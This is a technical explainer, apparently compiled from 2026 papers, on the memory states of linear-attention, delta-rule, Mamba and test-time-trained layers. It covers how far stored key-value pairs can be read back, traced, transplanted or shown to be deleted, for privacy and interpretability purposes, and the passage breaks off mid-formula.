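# Inspecting the contents of fast-weight and recurrent memory states

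## What are these memory states, and what does it mean to inspect one?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it, so it needs some record of what came earlier. Most models keep this record as a list that grows with every token. An increasing number of models released in 2025 and 2026 keep part of it in a fixed-size block of numbers that they rewrite at every step.

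A memory state is any block of numbers that a model rewrites while running and reads later. It can be a vector, a matrix or the weights of a small neural network that keeps learning during use. Developers adopted fixed-size states to save computation and hardware memory, because a list with an entry for each token grows with the length of the document. Fixed-size states are harder to read than such a list because all the tokens have altered the same numbers. Inspecting a state means finding out what those numbers encode and how they affect the model's later output.

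One reason to inspect a memory state is to protect private data. An assistant that carries a state from one request to the next may retain facts that the user typed much earlier. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* that someone can check the wording of a written summary of a conversation, but a state leaves no such record of which facts can still be recovered.

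### What softmax attention keeps

In a transformer, the standard design for language models, a vector for the current token passes upward through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its own result to that vector, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Information from earlier tokens enters through attention layers. An attention layer multiplies the token's vector by three learned matrices to obtain a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, where $t$ is the token's position in the text. It then computes

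$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} \frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t^\top k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}\; v_i$$

The dot product $q_t^\top k_i$ scores how well the current query matches the key of token $i$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the key's dimension, keeps the scores in a moderate range. The fraction is the softmax function, which turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The output $o_t$ is the weighted average of all the values.

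The layer stores a key and a value for every past token so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. This store, called the key–value (KV) cache, grows in proportion to the length of the text. Its entries are in the same order as the tokens, so the fifty-seventh entry belongs to the fifty-seventh token. Fu and colleagues cite an earlier study, KV-Cloak, which showed that a provider holding the cache can recover the user's prompt from the entries of a single layer.

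### A sum in place of a list

Linear attention removes the exponential and the normalising fraction. What remains is $\sum_i (q_t^\top k_i)\, v_i$, and since the same query appears in every term, the layer can add up the rest in advance and apply the query at the end:

$$\text{write: } S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top \qquad\qquad \text{read: } o_t = S_t^\top q_t$$

Here $S_t$ is a $d_k \times d_v$ matrix that starts as all zeros, where $d_v$ is the length of a value vector. The outer product $k_t v_t^\top$ is a matrix containing every entry of the key multiplied by every entry of the value. The layer writes by adding this matrix to $S$, after which it can discard $k_t$ and $v_t$. It reads by multiplying $S$ by the query. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026), like many papers, writes the recurrence with the matrix transposed, which makes no substantive difference.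 Real layers add feature maps, normalising terms and output gates around this core.

Suppose the model writes the value 3 under a key of length one, and later writes 5 under the same key. Reading with that key returns their sum, 8. The state would be the same if the two values had been 1 and 7, or if the model had written 8 once. Keys that overlap without being identical also interfere with each other's reads, an error known as crosstalk.

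### Writing a correction, and forgetting

The delta rule changes the write. Before storing a value, the layer reads out whatever the state currently returns for the key, and stores only the difference:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}^\top k_t)^\top$$

The layer computes the write strength $\beta_t$, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. With $\beta_t = 1$, the second write in the example replaces the 3 with a 5, and the state ends up identical to one in which the 3 had never appeared. With $\beta_t = 0.5$, the read returns 4, a blend of the two values. The final state alone therefore may not show which values were written.

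*Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) gives a second interpretation of the same formula, as one step of gradient descent, the ordinary training procedure for neural networks, on the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert S^\top k_t - v_t\rVert^2$. In that sense, a delta-rule layer trains a tiny linear model on its input while processing it.

The delta rule can revise an association only when a matching key comes along, and it has no way to clear out stale material in bulk. Gated DeltaNet, a layer that several current models use, adds a decay factor $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1:

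$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\, S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and with $\alpha_t = 1$ the update is the delta rule with its terms rearranged. Decay compounds with each token, so at a constant $\alpha$ of 0.99, a write that no later key overlaps falls to 37% of its strength after a hundred tokens and to about 0.004% after a thousand. Learned gates vary from token to token, so real forgetting is far less regular than this, and a layer that sets $\alpha_t$ close to 1 can hold material for a long time. Cerruti and colleagues note that the decay applies to the whole matrix at once, so the layer loses some of the selectivity that made the delta rule attractive.

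Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, narrows that drawback by giving each row of the matrix its own decay rate. In the formula, a diagonal matrix $D_t$ replaces the single number:

$$S_t = (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\, D_t\, S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

In KDA, the same $\beta_t$ controls both how much old content the layer erases and how much new content it writes. Gated DeltaNet-2, from Hatamizadeh and colleagues, uses separate gates, one for each coordinate of the key when erasing and one for each coordinate of the value when writing. An inspector therefore needs the gates as well as the keys and values, because two layers that receive the same keys and values can end up with quite different states if their gates differ.

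### State-space layers, and memories that learn

State-space models reach a similar place from another direction, the mathematics of dynamical systems. Mamba, the best-known family, carries a hidden vector $h_t$:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

The layer's input at position $t$ is $x_t$ and its output is $y_t$. $A_t$ determines how much of the old state survives, $B_t$ how the input enters the state, and $C_t$ which parts of the state reach the output. Earlier state-space layers used the same three matrices at every position. Mamba computes $B_t$, $C_t$ and a step size $\Delta_t$ from the current input, and sets $A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$ with a learned matrix $A$, so how fast the layer forgets depends on the text. As Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, the weights that produce $A_t$, $B_t$, $C_t$ and $\Delta_t$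 stay fixed while the model runs, and only these four quantities and the state vary.

The successor, Mamba-2, makes the kinship with linear attention plain. Each of its heads (a head is one of several parallel units in a layer, with a state of its own) keeps a matrix and updates it as

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$$

with a single decay factor per head. This is additive linear attention with forgetting, and it has no correction step. Tan and colleagues use other letters and speak of write and read directions, but the write direction does the work of a key and the read direction that of a query.

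In a test-time-trained memory the state is itself a small neural network $f$ with weights $\theta$, which the model updates by gradient steps on the text it is processing:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta_{t-1}; x_t), \qquad o_t = f_{\theta_t}(q_t)$$

The loss $\ell$ measures the network's error on the current input, $\nabla_\theta\,\ell$ is the gradient of that loss, and $\eta$ is the step size. The delta rule is the special case in which $f$ is a single matrix and $\ell$ is the squared error given earlier. When $f$ has several layers with a nonlinearity between them, the state is no longer a plain sum of key–value products, and researchers disagree about what it stores. The survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places the research systems Titans, TTT-E2E and In-Place TTT in this group and names drift, instability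 and a poorly matched objective as the group's main risks. In a distinction that matters for inspection, the survey classes recurrent states and KV caches as implicit memory, which has no separate interface for reading or writing, and test-time-trained modules as explicit memory, which has one.

### Where the idea came from

Networks that rewrite some of their own weights are older than the transformer. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, trace the idea to Christoph von der Malsburg, who in 1981 proposed combining slow, context-independent weights with fast weights that change with the context. By their account Jürgen Schmidhuber's papers of 1991 to 1993 described the first networks that learned to do the rewriting by gradient descent. A slow network produced pairs of vectors, and the outer products of those pairs accumulated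 into the weights of a fast one. (Schmidhuber co-wrote the account, so a reader may want to treat its claims of priority with some care.)

Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016), in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, revived the scheme with a matrix that stored the network's past activity and was multiplied by 0.95 at each step. They showed that reading from this matrix amounts to attending to earlier hidden vectors in proportion to their similarity to the current one. They tested the network on strings of letter–digit pairs, where it had to return the digit paired with a given letter. With 20 recurrent units, the fast-weight network got 1.81% of the strings wrong, while an LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the time, got 60.81% wrong. With 100 units, neither made any errors, so the matrix helped mainly when the network had few recurrent units. Schlag and colleagues then proved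 that linear attention is the same mechanism as Schmidhuber's, apart from normalisation, and updated its memory with the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff had introduced in 1960.

### Which models carry such states, and how large the states are

Nearly all released models that use these layers are hybrids. They combine recurrent layers, which update a fixed-size state once per token, with softmax-attention layers, which keep a KV cache. Examples include Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Nvidia's Nemotron-H and Nemotron 3, IBM's Granite 4.0-H, and Falcon-H1 from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The layer counts below for Kimi Linear, Nemotron-H and the largest Qwen3.5 come from *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026).

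The count for Qwen3.5-2B comes from Fu and colleagues, the row for AliceAI comes from that model's technical report, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), and the remaining rows come from Tan and colleagues.

| Model | Recurrent part | Attention part |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear | 20 KDA layers | 7 layers |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 18 Gated DeltaNet layers | 6 layers |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 45 Gated DeltaNet layers | 15 layers |
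| Nemotron-H 8B | 24 Mamba-2 layers | 4 layers |
| Falcon-H1 7B | about two thirds of the head budget in each layer | about one third |
| Kimi K3 | 3 KDA layers for every attention layer | 1 in 4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 3 Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer | 1 in 4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 34 KDA layers | 11 sparse-attention layers |
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B | 3 KDA layers for every attention layer | 1 in 4 |

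Nemotron 3 combines Mamba-2 layers with attention. The Mamba layers use a constant amount of memory while the model generates text, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Nemotron 3 swaps pure Transformers for a Mamba hybrid*. Some of the strongest openly downloadable models are also hybrids. Of the eleven that Tan and colleagues compared on 22 September 2026, five have recurrent layers: Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and three versions of Qwen3.8. All eleven keep some form of attention over individual past tokens, so none relies on a fixed-size state alone. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained K3, on 5 November, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The only architectural change in that report is to the full-attention layers, so K3's recurrent KDA layers presumably remain.

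In Qwen3.5-2B, each head of a Gated DeltaNet layer keeps a 128 by 128 matrix, or 16,384 numbers. Fu and colleagues extracted the state of all 18 recurrent layers and counted 4,718,592 numbers, which works out to 16 heads per layer and, at two bytes per number, about 9.4 megabytes. The state stays this size however many tokens the model processes. A softmax-attention head with keys and values of 128 numbers each would add 256 numbers per token, so it would hold more numbers than the matrix after 64 tokens and reach 256 million after a million tokens.

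State size does not track model size. Judging by their names, Granite-4.0-H-350M has roughly a sixth as many weights as Qwen3.5-2B, but its recurrent state is larger, at 5,505,024 numbers. A hybrid model also carries other memory through a conversation. Its attention layers hold a KV cache, and its recurrent layers keep a small convolution state covering the last few tokens. A complete snapshot (a saved copy of the memory at one point in the text) has to include all three.

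### How a state differs from weights and from activations

Most research on the internals of language models studies either the slow weights, which are learned in training and stay fixed while the model runs, or the activations, which each layer computes for the current token. A memory state resembles both in some ways.

A memory state resembles weights in form. The matrix $S_t$ multiplies a query just as a weight matrix multiplies its input, and in a test-time-trained memory the state consists of network weights. But slow weights are the same for every user and are trained on so much text that it is very hard to trace their contents to particular documents. A state belongs to one session and starts from a known point, so anyone who has kept the session's text and the model can recompute it, up to small numerical differences between machines. This recomputation is called replay, and it is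 almost never possible for someone inspecting slow weights.

Activations also depend on the current text, but the model discards most of them once a layer has finished. The residual stream for one token carries information up through the layers, while the memory state carries information forward to later tokens. A fact stored in the state early in a conversation can therefore affect a much later answer, even if the application has since dropped the original sentence from the prompt. How long this lasts depends partly on the operator because, as Fu and colleagues observe, the serving system determines whether to carry the state forward or start afresh.

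### Four tasks under one name

Inspection covers four tasks: recovering content from a state, tracing an output back to its inputs, changing the state to see what follows, and verifying that something is absent. These tasks call for different methods and support different conclusions.

Recovering content means getting facts, text or stored pairs out of the numbers. An inspector can read a matrix state with the layer's own read operation, but this needs the right key, which the inspector may not have. The usual alternative is a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict some property from the state. A successful probe shows that the state contains the information in a form the probe can detect, but not that the model uses it. The information may still be present if the probe fails.

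Fu and colleagues ran into that second gap. They put instructions into invented conversations, telling Qwen3.5-2B how to respond to certain commands, and trained probes on 8,192 of the numbers in its state, or 0.174% of the total. For one command, the probe picked the right rule out of four for 47 of 128 people it had not been trained on, where guessing would get about 32. The model itself followed the rule for 123 of the 128. The researchers had chosen which numbers to probe before seeing the labels for this command, so the probe may have missed relevant parts of the state. The model could also use its attention cache. Either could explain the difference, so the result doesn't show how much of the rule the state held.

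Tracing asks which earlier tokens produced a given output. The update equations help here, because unrolling them gives each past token an explicit weight. In Mamba-2 the value of token $i$ enters the output at position $t$ with the weight $(q_t^\top k_i)$ times every decay factor between the two positions. Under the delta rule the weight is

$$\beta_i\; k_i^\top (I - \beta_{i+1} k_{i+1} k_{i+1}^\top)\cdots(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\, q_t$$

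so every later key can alter the share of an earlier token. These weights are exact for a single layer, given its keys and gates. They cannot come from the final state alone, which holds only the total; someone has to log the keys as the model runs or replay the text. They also stop at the edge of the layer, while a model's answer depends on dozens of layers in sequence.

A researcher can also change the state and observe how the output changes. In state transplantation, Fu and colleagues took two conversations with the same public text but different private instructions, and replaced the recurrent state of one with that of the other just before the next user message. They left the attention cache unchanged. They measured how far the model's preference moved towards the answer that fitted the conversation the new state came from, and copied a state onto itself as a control. Unlike a probe,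 this experiment can show that the model uses what the state contains. It does not by itself show which numbers in the state caused the effect or how they encoded the information.

An operator may need to verify that a memory state does not contain certain information, either because a user asked a service to delete it or to be sure that one customer's data has not reached another's session. A KV cache has entries for particular tokens, which an operator can at least find and remove. Fu and colleagues stress that a recurrent state has no such entry to evict, because each number mixes contributions from many tokens. They also cite work on delta-rule attention in which masking a record stopped the model from producing the exact answer, but a question that named the right candidate could still bring the information out, so a failed query is weak evidence of deletion. Replaying the session without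 the passage produces a state that never received it, provided that the operator has kept the rest of the text and nothing else in it repeats the passage.

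## Can stored key-value pairs be read back out of a memory matrix?

Someone who has a saved matrix and the key under which the model wrote a value can approximately recover that value. The accuracy depends on the other keys the model has used. Without the key, they can recover much less, because many different sets of key-value pairs add up to the same matrix.

### Reading with a stored key

Take an additive memory after $N$ writes, $S = \sum_j k_j v_j^\top$, and suppose that every key has length one. A query with the stored key $k_i$ returns

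$$S^\top k_i = v_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (k_j^\top k_i)\, v_j$$

A query returns the wanted value in full, plus crosstalk from every other stored value in proportion to the overlap between its key and the query. Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues (2026) state in *Triadic Linear Attention* that a lossless read requires the query to be orthogonal to the keys of all the other pairs. Because the layer returns a single vector, an inspector can't separate the wanted value from the crosstalk using the read alone.

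Two pairs in two dimensions are enough to show the effect. Let $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, whose dot product is 0.6, and let $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0, 1)$. The model writes $(k_1, v_1)$ and then $(k_2, v_2)$.

| Storage rule | Resulting matrix $S$ | Read with $k_1$ | Read with $k_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | $\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.6\\ 0 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}$ | (1, 0.6) | (0.6, 1) |
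| Delta rule, write strength 1 | $\begin{pmatrix}0.64 & 0.6\\ -0.48 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}$ | (0.64, 0.6) | (0, 1) |

With additive storage both reads are off by the same amount, 0.6. Under the delta rule the layer first reads the matrix with $k_2$ and gets $(0.6, 0)$, which is the part of $v_1$ that leaks through the overlap. It subtracts this from $v_2$ and stores the difference, $(-0.6, 1)$, under $k_2$. The newest pair then comes back exactly. The older one has moved, because any delta-rule write changes what an earlier key returns by

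$$\beta_t\,(k_t^\top k_i)\,(v_t - S_{t-1}^\top k_t)$$

which here is $0.6 \times (-0.6, 1) = (-0.36, 0.6)$. The error on the older pair is now about 0.70, a little worse than under plain addition. If the model had written the pairs in the opposite order, $v_1$ would come back exactly and $k_2$ would return $(0.6, 0.64)$. So an inspector who reads a delta-rule state needs to know the order of the writes to judge which reads to trust. (Researchers who edit facts in slow weights use a similar rank-one correction, a single outer product added to a trained matrix.)

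The bias towards recent writes is deliberate. Schlag and colleagues trained small networks on sequences of 40 key-value pairs drawn from 20 keys, so keys often received a new value and the network had to return the latest one. Additive storage failed, while the delta rule outperformed every other update rule tested.

### Many sets of pairs give the same matrix

Stack the keys as the rows of a matrix $K$ and the values as the rows of a matrix $V$. The additive state is then $S = K^\top V$. For any invertible $N \times N$ matrix $M$,

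$$S = K^\top V = (K^\top M)(M^{-1} V)$$

so each choice of $M$ gives another list of $N$ keys and $N$ values with exactly the same sum. The additive matrix in the example could equally have come from the keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ with the values $(1, 0.6)$ and $(0, 0.8)$. An inspector who saw only the four numbers would have no reason to prefer the true pairs.

A common way to break such ties is the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into orthogonal directions ranked by strength. Applied to the example, it gives the keys $(0.89, 0.45)$ and $(0.45, -0.89)$ with the values $(0.89, 0.89)$ and $(0.45, -0.45)$. The model wrote none of these, because the decomposition always produces orthogonal keys and the real keys overlapped.

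The matrix does determine a pair of subspaces. Nazari and Rusch (2026), in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, prove for a family of linear-attention layers that one side of the state lies within the span of the stored keys and the other within the span of the stored values. An inspector can therefore rule out some outputs, because if the state has no component along a direction in value space, no query can produce an output in that direction. This helps only with short or strongly repetitive texts. A head with 128-dimensional keys can receive 128 linearly independent keys within 128 tokens, after which their span is the whole space and excludes nothing, just as two keys fill the plane in the two-dimensional example.

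The coordinates of a state also have little meaning on their own. Nazari and Rusch show that rotating all the keys and queries of a DeltaNet or Gated DeltaNet layer in the same way leaves the layer's outputs identical, although every number in the state may change. Training could have settled on any of these rotations. Real layers restrict this freedom somewhat because they apply a short convolution to each key channel separately, and a rotation would mix the channels. Even so, interpreting a row of the state requires the slow weights that produced the keys.

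### What changes when the text survives

Suppose now that the operator has logged the conversation. A replay gives back every key, and with the keys the problem becomes ordinary linear algebra. Reading an additive state with all $N$ keys gives $KS = KK^\top V$. The matrix $KK^\top$ holds the overlaps between keys. If the keys are linearly independent, an inspector can invert it and remove the crosstalk completely:

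$$V = (KK^\top)^{-1} K S$$

In the example, correcting the two reads $(1, 0.6)$ and $(0.6, 1)$ for the overlap of 0.6 recovers the original values, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$.

The delta rule needs one more step. Haller, Laitenberger and Akbik (2026), in *PACE*, rewrite the update of Gated DeltaNet as $S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + k_t u_t^\top$, where the vector that the layer really stores is the delta value

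$$u_t = \beta_t\,(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1}^\top k_t)$$

In this form the state is again a sum of outer products, with known decay factors in front. The inversion returns the delta values, $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.6, 1)$ in the example. The inspector then runs the writes forward and adds back $(0.6, 0)$, which the state returned for $k_2$ before the second write. This recovers both $v_2$ and $v_1$, even though the delta rule had damaged the first pair. The layer can no longer read $v_1$ cleanly with its own operation, but anyone who has both keys and the order of the writes can still recover it fully from the matrix.

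The inversion works only when there are no more pairs than key dimensions, so a head with 128-dimensional keys supports it for at most 128 tokens. With more tokens, the equations have infinitely many solutions. Inverting nearly parallel keys also magnifies any rounding error in the saved copy of the matrix.

Someone who can recompute the keys from the text can recompute the values in the same pass, so they have no need to extract them. With a full log, an inspector can instead test how well the state still returns each pair by querying it with each recomputed key and comparing the result with the recomputed value. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory*, describe an earlier method, LoLA, that measures this kind of self-recall error to find the pairs a linear-attention state holds poorly, then keeps those pairs in a small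 separate cache.

The harder case lies in between, when an inspector suspects that a certain sentence went into the state but doesn't have the rest of the text. The inspector can compute the first layer's keys, because each depends only on its token and at most a few neighbours. Schlag and colleagues point out that the input to every later layer already carries information from the whole context, so the keys there depend on text the inspector lacks. Running the model on the suspected sentence alone gives only approximate keys for those layers.

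A small error in a guessed key can become a larger error in the value read out. Nazari and Rusch calculate that, in the worst case, the relative error grows by a factor equal to the condition number of the state, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. For the additive matrix above, that ratio is 2, so a 1% error in the key could become a 2% error in the value. When a few directions dominate a state, the ratio is far larger, and a small key error along a strong direction can produce an output error larger than a weakly stored value.

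### How many pairs a matrix can hold

A space of $d_k$ dimensions can hold at most $d_k$ mutually orthogonal vectors, so some crosstalk is unavoidable once a head stores more than $d_k$ pairs. Schlag and colleagues tested this limit with 64-dimensional keys. Their networks read a list of random key-value pairs, with between 20 and 600 distinct keys, and then had to return the value for one key. Linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs. With feature maps that expanded the keys to 128, 256 and 384 dimensions, errors began near those numbers of pairs. Softmax attention did better than all of these, although it also had trouble converging with more than 500 keys.

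The errors grow gradually past the limit. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, computed the expected ratio of noise to signal in a read when keys and values are random Gaussian vectors and the query equals a stored key. For an additive memory the ratio of the squared lengths is

$$\mathrm{SNR}^{-1} \approx \frac{N}{d_k}$$

With 128-dimensional keys, the noise matches the signal after 128 pairs and is almost eight times as strong after 1,000. The same calculation for the exponential kernel of softmax attention, at the usual scaling, gives a noise-to-signal ratio of $N / e^{2(\sqrt{d_k} - 1)}$, or roughly one in a million for 1,000 pairs and the same key size. The comparison leaves out softmax normalisation and assumes random keys, so it shows the size of the gap but predicts little about any particular model.

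If the memory forgets with a constant decay factor of 0.99, the total noise stops growing. Extending the calculation of Zhong and colleagues to this case shows that the noise levels off at about 0.4 times the signal of a fresh write. But a pair written 100 tokens earlier has also faded, so the noise is about three times its signal.

Language models routinely run far beyond the capacity limit. Schlag and colleagues trained models on Wikipedia articles and carried the state from one segment to the next without resetting it. They scored the models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. The additive model's test perplexity rose above 260, while the delta-rule model, with a state of the same size, reached 29.4. A good update rule can therefore make a memory useful for prediction even when it cannot hold every pair.

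Real keys are not random, and Zhang and colleagues replace the assumption of randomness with the measured overlaps between keys. They study a purely additive memory that first maps each key to $R$ random features, chosen so that the dot product of two mapped keys approximates a similarity measure $K_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. They measure the quality of a read by the cosine of the angle between the returned vector and the true value, and find that when the values are random or nearly so it is about

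$$C_i \approx \Big[\,1 + \frac{N-1}{R} + \sum_{j \neq i} K_{ij}^2\,\Big]^{-1/2}$$

The term $(N-1)/R$ is noise from the approximation, and a larger memory reduces it. If the keys hardly overlap, a cosine of 0.95 requires about 9.3 features per stored pair. The sum of squared overlaps doesn't depend on $R$, so it limits the cosine unless the keys themselves change. For example, if ten other items each have a similarity of 0.5 to the one being read, the cosine can't exceed about 0.53, however large the memory is.

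This formula agrees with the worked example, where the overlap of 0.6 gives $1/\sqrt{1.36}$, or 0.86, the cosine between the additive read $(1, 0.6)$ and the true value $(1, 0)$. For random keys, the squared overlaps average $1/d_k$, so their sum reduces to the $N/d_k$ of Zhong and colleagues.

The formula implies that how well a pair can be read back depends on the other pairs stored with it. A record that resembles many others in the same session will come back badly, while a distinctive one may come back well from the same matrix. Zhang and colleagues show that when values are correlated, retrieval depends on the similarities among keys and among values together. If two similar keys hold the same value, their crosstalk points in the right direction and the read looks clean. The researchers tested the theory on synthetic keys and on the internal representations of image models, including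 medical scans, and report a close match with measured retrieval. The theory covers only plain addition and queries that equal a stored key, so it doesn't describe a delta-rule layer with decay.

Sieberling and colleagues raise the limit by enlarging the state. Their layer writes each value under two keys at once, a normal one and a short one of dimension $E$, and a read multiplies the two overlaps:

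$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} (q_t^\top k_s)\,(q_t'^\top k_s')\, v_s$$

A stored pair now interferes only when both of its keys overlap with the queries. In a recall test with 16-dimensional heads, each doubling of $E$ roughly doubled the number of pairs the network could store, up to about 16 times as many at $E = 16$.

The gain shrinks in real language models. A Gated DeltaNet with about 380 million parameters averaged 26.2% on six tasks that depend on recalling details from the text. Quadrupling its state in this way raised the average to 31.1%, while other ways of building a state of the same size gave 27.3% to 28.5%. A transformer of similar size scored 41.6%.

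### Which directions of a trained state matter

Trained models appear to use much less of a memory matrix than capacity formulas allow. Nazari and Rusch measure this by the effective rank of a state, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It ranges from near 1, when one direction dominates, to the full dimension, when all directions are equally strong. In the example, the additive matrix has an effective rank of 1.25 out of a possible 2, and the delta-rule matrix has 1.64. In a DeltaNet language model with 370 million parameters, Nazari and Rusch found a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones, in line with earlier studies.

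They then removed part of the state by deleting a subset of the key channels, along with the matching query channels, and briefly fine-tuned the model to recover. In a Gated DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters, deleting half of the channels lowered average accuracy on general language tests only slightly, from 59.4% to 58.3% when the channels were chosen by a gradient-based score and to 57.8% when they were chosen at random. Random deletion did nearly as well, which suggests that the model spreads what it needs for prediction over many channels, though the fine-tuning also gives it a chance to adjust how it uses the remaining ones.

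Retrieval of specific facts suffered much more. The researchers halved the state with their own method, which selects channels so that no remaining direction is nearly redundant. The recurrent model's score fell from 81.3% to 61.9% on a test that hides a sentence in 4,000 tokens of other text, and from 38.8% to 27.5% on RULER, a broader set of retrieval tasks. Qwen3.5 9B, a hybrid, stayed at 100% on the hidden-sentence test and fell only from 93.9% to 93.6% on RULER, probably because its attention layers supplied the facts.

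Judging by the recurrent model's losses, exact recall seems to depend on capacity that general prediction can do without. An inspector who keeps only the strongest directions of a state and discards the rest as noise may therefore lose information needed for exact recall.

The largest numbers in a state don't identify particular memories either. Haller and colleagues examined the states of four Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 hybrids, with between 4 and 35 billion parameters, while the models read Wikipedia text. The large entries lined up in columns, each corresponding to one coordinate of the value. The columns disappeared when the researchers recomputed the states with the coordinates of the delta value shuffled at every token, but remained when they shuffled the coordinates of the keys. So certain value channels stay large from token to token, and their contributions add up in the same columns. A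 bright column in a picture of the state mostly reflects these channels and is weak evidence of what the user typed.

These experiments were meant to compress states, but the results also bear on how exact a saved copy has to be. Storing the recurrent state of Qwen3.5-9B at four bits per number, which allows only 16 levels within each small group of entries, lowered the average over five benchmarks from 84.5 to 80.0. Keeping a quarter of the heads at eight bits brought it back to 83.7. The model tolerates coarse states well, though its attention layers still had their exact cache. When the keys are close to parallel, the inversion that recovers values from known keys is much more sensitive to this loss of precision than the model is.

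### A memory with separate slots

Stored pairs are easier to read back when each write changes only a small part of the memory. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (Zhao and Jones, 2026) describes a test-time-trained memory of this kind, with 262,144 slots that each hold a value vector. The layer splits a query in two and compares each half with 512 learned half-keys. Each combination of two half-keys identifies one slot, so about a thousand comparisons are enough to search all the slots. The layer then returns a weighted average of the values in the eight best-matching slots.

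The layer writes to memory after the model has processed a chunk of text. For each slot the chunk used, a gradient step moves the stored value towards the value the layer should have returned. When several tokens used the same slot, the layer averages their corrections. It pairs each token's query with the next token's value, so a slot comes to associate a piece of text with what followed it.

Zhao and Jones traced what a small 12-layer model retrieved from such a memory. They hid five passkeys, each a six-digit number with a short identifier, in about 4,000 tokens of fiction and asked for one of them. For each digit the model generated, they listed the eight slots it retrieved in layer 2 and the eight in layer 10. For each slot they showed the token that served as the query at the latest write, the token stored as its target, and the surrounding words. Most slots held the correct next digit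 and came from the right place in the text. Others held digits from a different passkey or words from unrelated sentences. The model still got all six digits right because the correct slots outweighed the rest.

This is as close as any of these memories comes to a list of readable entries, but a single value vector can't contain the words around a token, so the researchers must have separately recorded which token last wrote to each slot. Because several tokens can write to one slot in the same chunk, a label with a single token may leave out other contributors. The demonstration covers one example, after the model had read the text four times. In the wider experiments, accuracy was often below 10% after one reading, above 50% in many cases after two, and above 70% after further readings.

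A model may not use a slot even if its contents can be read. For each token, the layer uses a gate between 0 and 1 to mix the retrieved value with one computed from the current input. In models that also had full attention over the whole text, training pushed the gates close to zero, so the slots' contents had little effect. Where the model did rely on the memory, the gate values showed when. On a Wikipedia article about Sakana AI that the model had not seen in training, the gate in layer 10 rose on names, such as those of the company's founders, and stayed low on ordinary words.

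Slots also don't prevent forgetting. The researchers had models adapt to six kinds of text in turn, including legal opinions, medical papers and chat logs. After each stage the models predicted that kind of text better, but the improvement often vanished once later stages had overwritten the slots.

### Mamba's recall as a hash table

The non-uniqueness of the matrix matters less when an inspector can list all the possible keys. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, used this to decode the whole contents of a trained memory. Their task presents a list of random key–value pairs drawn from a fixed vocabulary, then repeats the keys in a different order, and the network has to produce the matching values. They removed the gates, decay and nonlinear functions from a single Mamba layer, leaving additive linear attention preceded by a two-token convolution.

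In their account of the trained network's recall circuit, the convolution combines each token with the one before it, so when a value arrives the layer also has access to its key. The layer compresses the previous token into a short vector and writes the current token under it. When a query token arrives, the layer compresses it in the same way, and the match with the stored key retrieves the value. The output weights then turn the result back into a token. In a test without the convolution, the network failed completely.

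The compression works as a hash function that preserves similarity. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that, for a large set of vectors, some mapping into far fewer dimensions nearly preserves the angles between them. Tokens that start out orthogonal stay almost orthogonal, and their small overlaps are the crosstalk.

The hidden state looks random, but Koren and colleagues decoded it by multiplying it on both sides by the network's own slow weights. This is equivalent to computing the query that each vocabulary token would produce, reading the state with all of these queries at once, and converting each output into token scores. The result is a table with one row and one column per vocabulary token, and in their illustration its bright cells closely match the true pairs. The weights are also not unique, since many different sets of weights carry out the same circuit. They therefore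 checked products of the weights that are identical in all equivalent networks, and found almost exactly the structure that the circuit predicts.

The same account predicts when recall will fail. For $F$ facts, an embedding width $D$, $M$ state numbers per channel and a vocabulary of $n$ tokens, the probability of a correct answer is about

$$p \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{M D}{aF + M}} - \sqrt{2 \ln n}\right)$$

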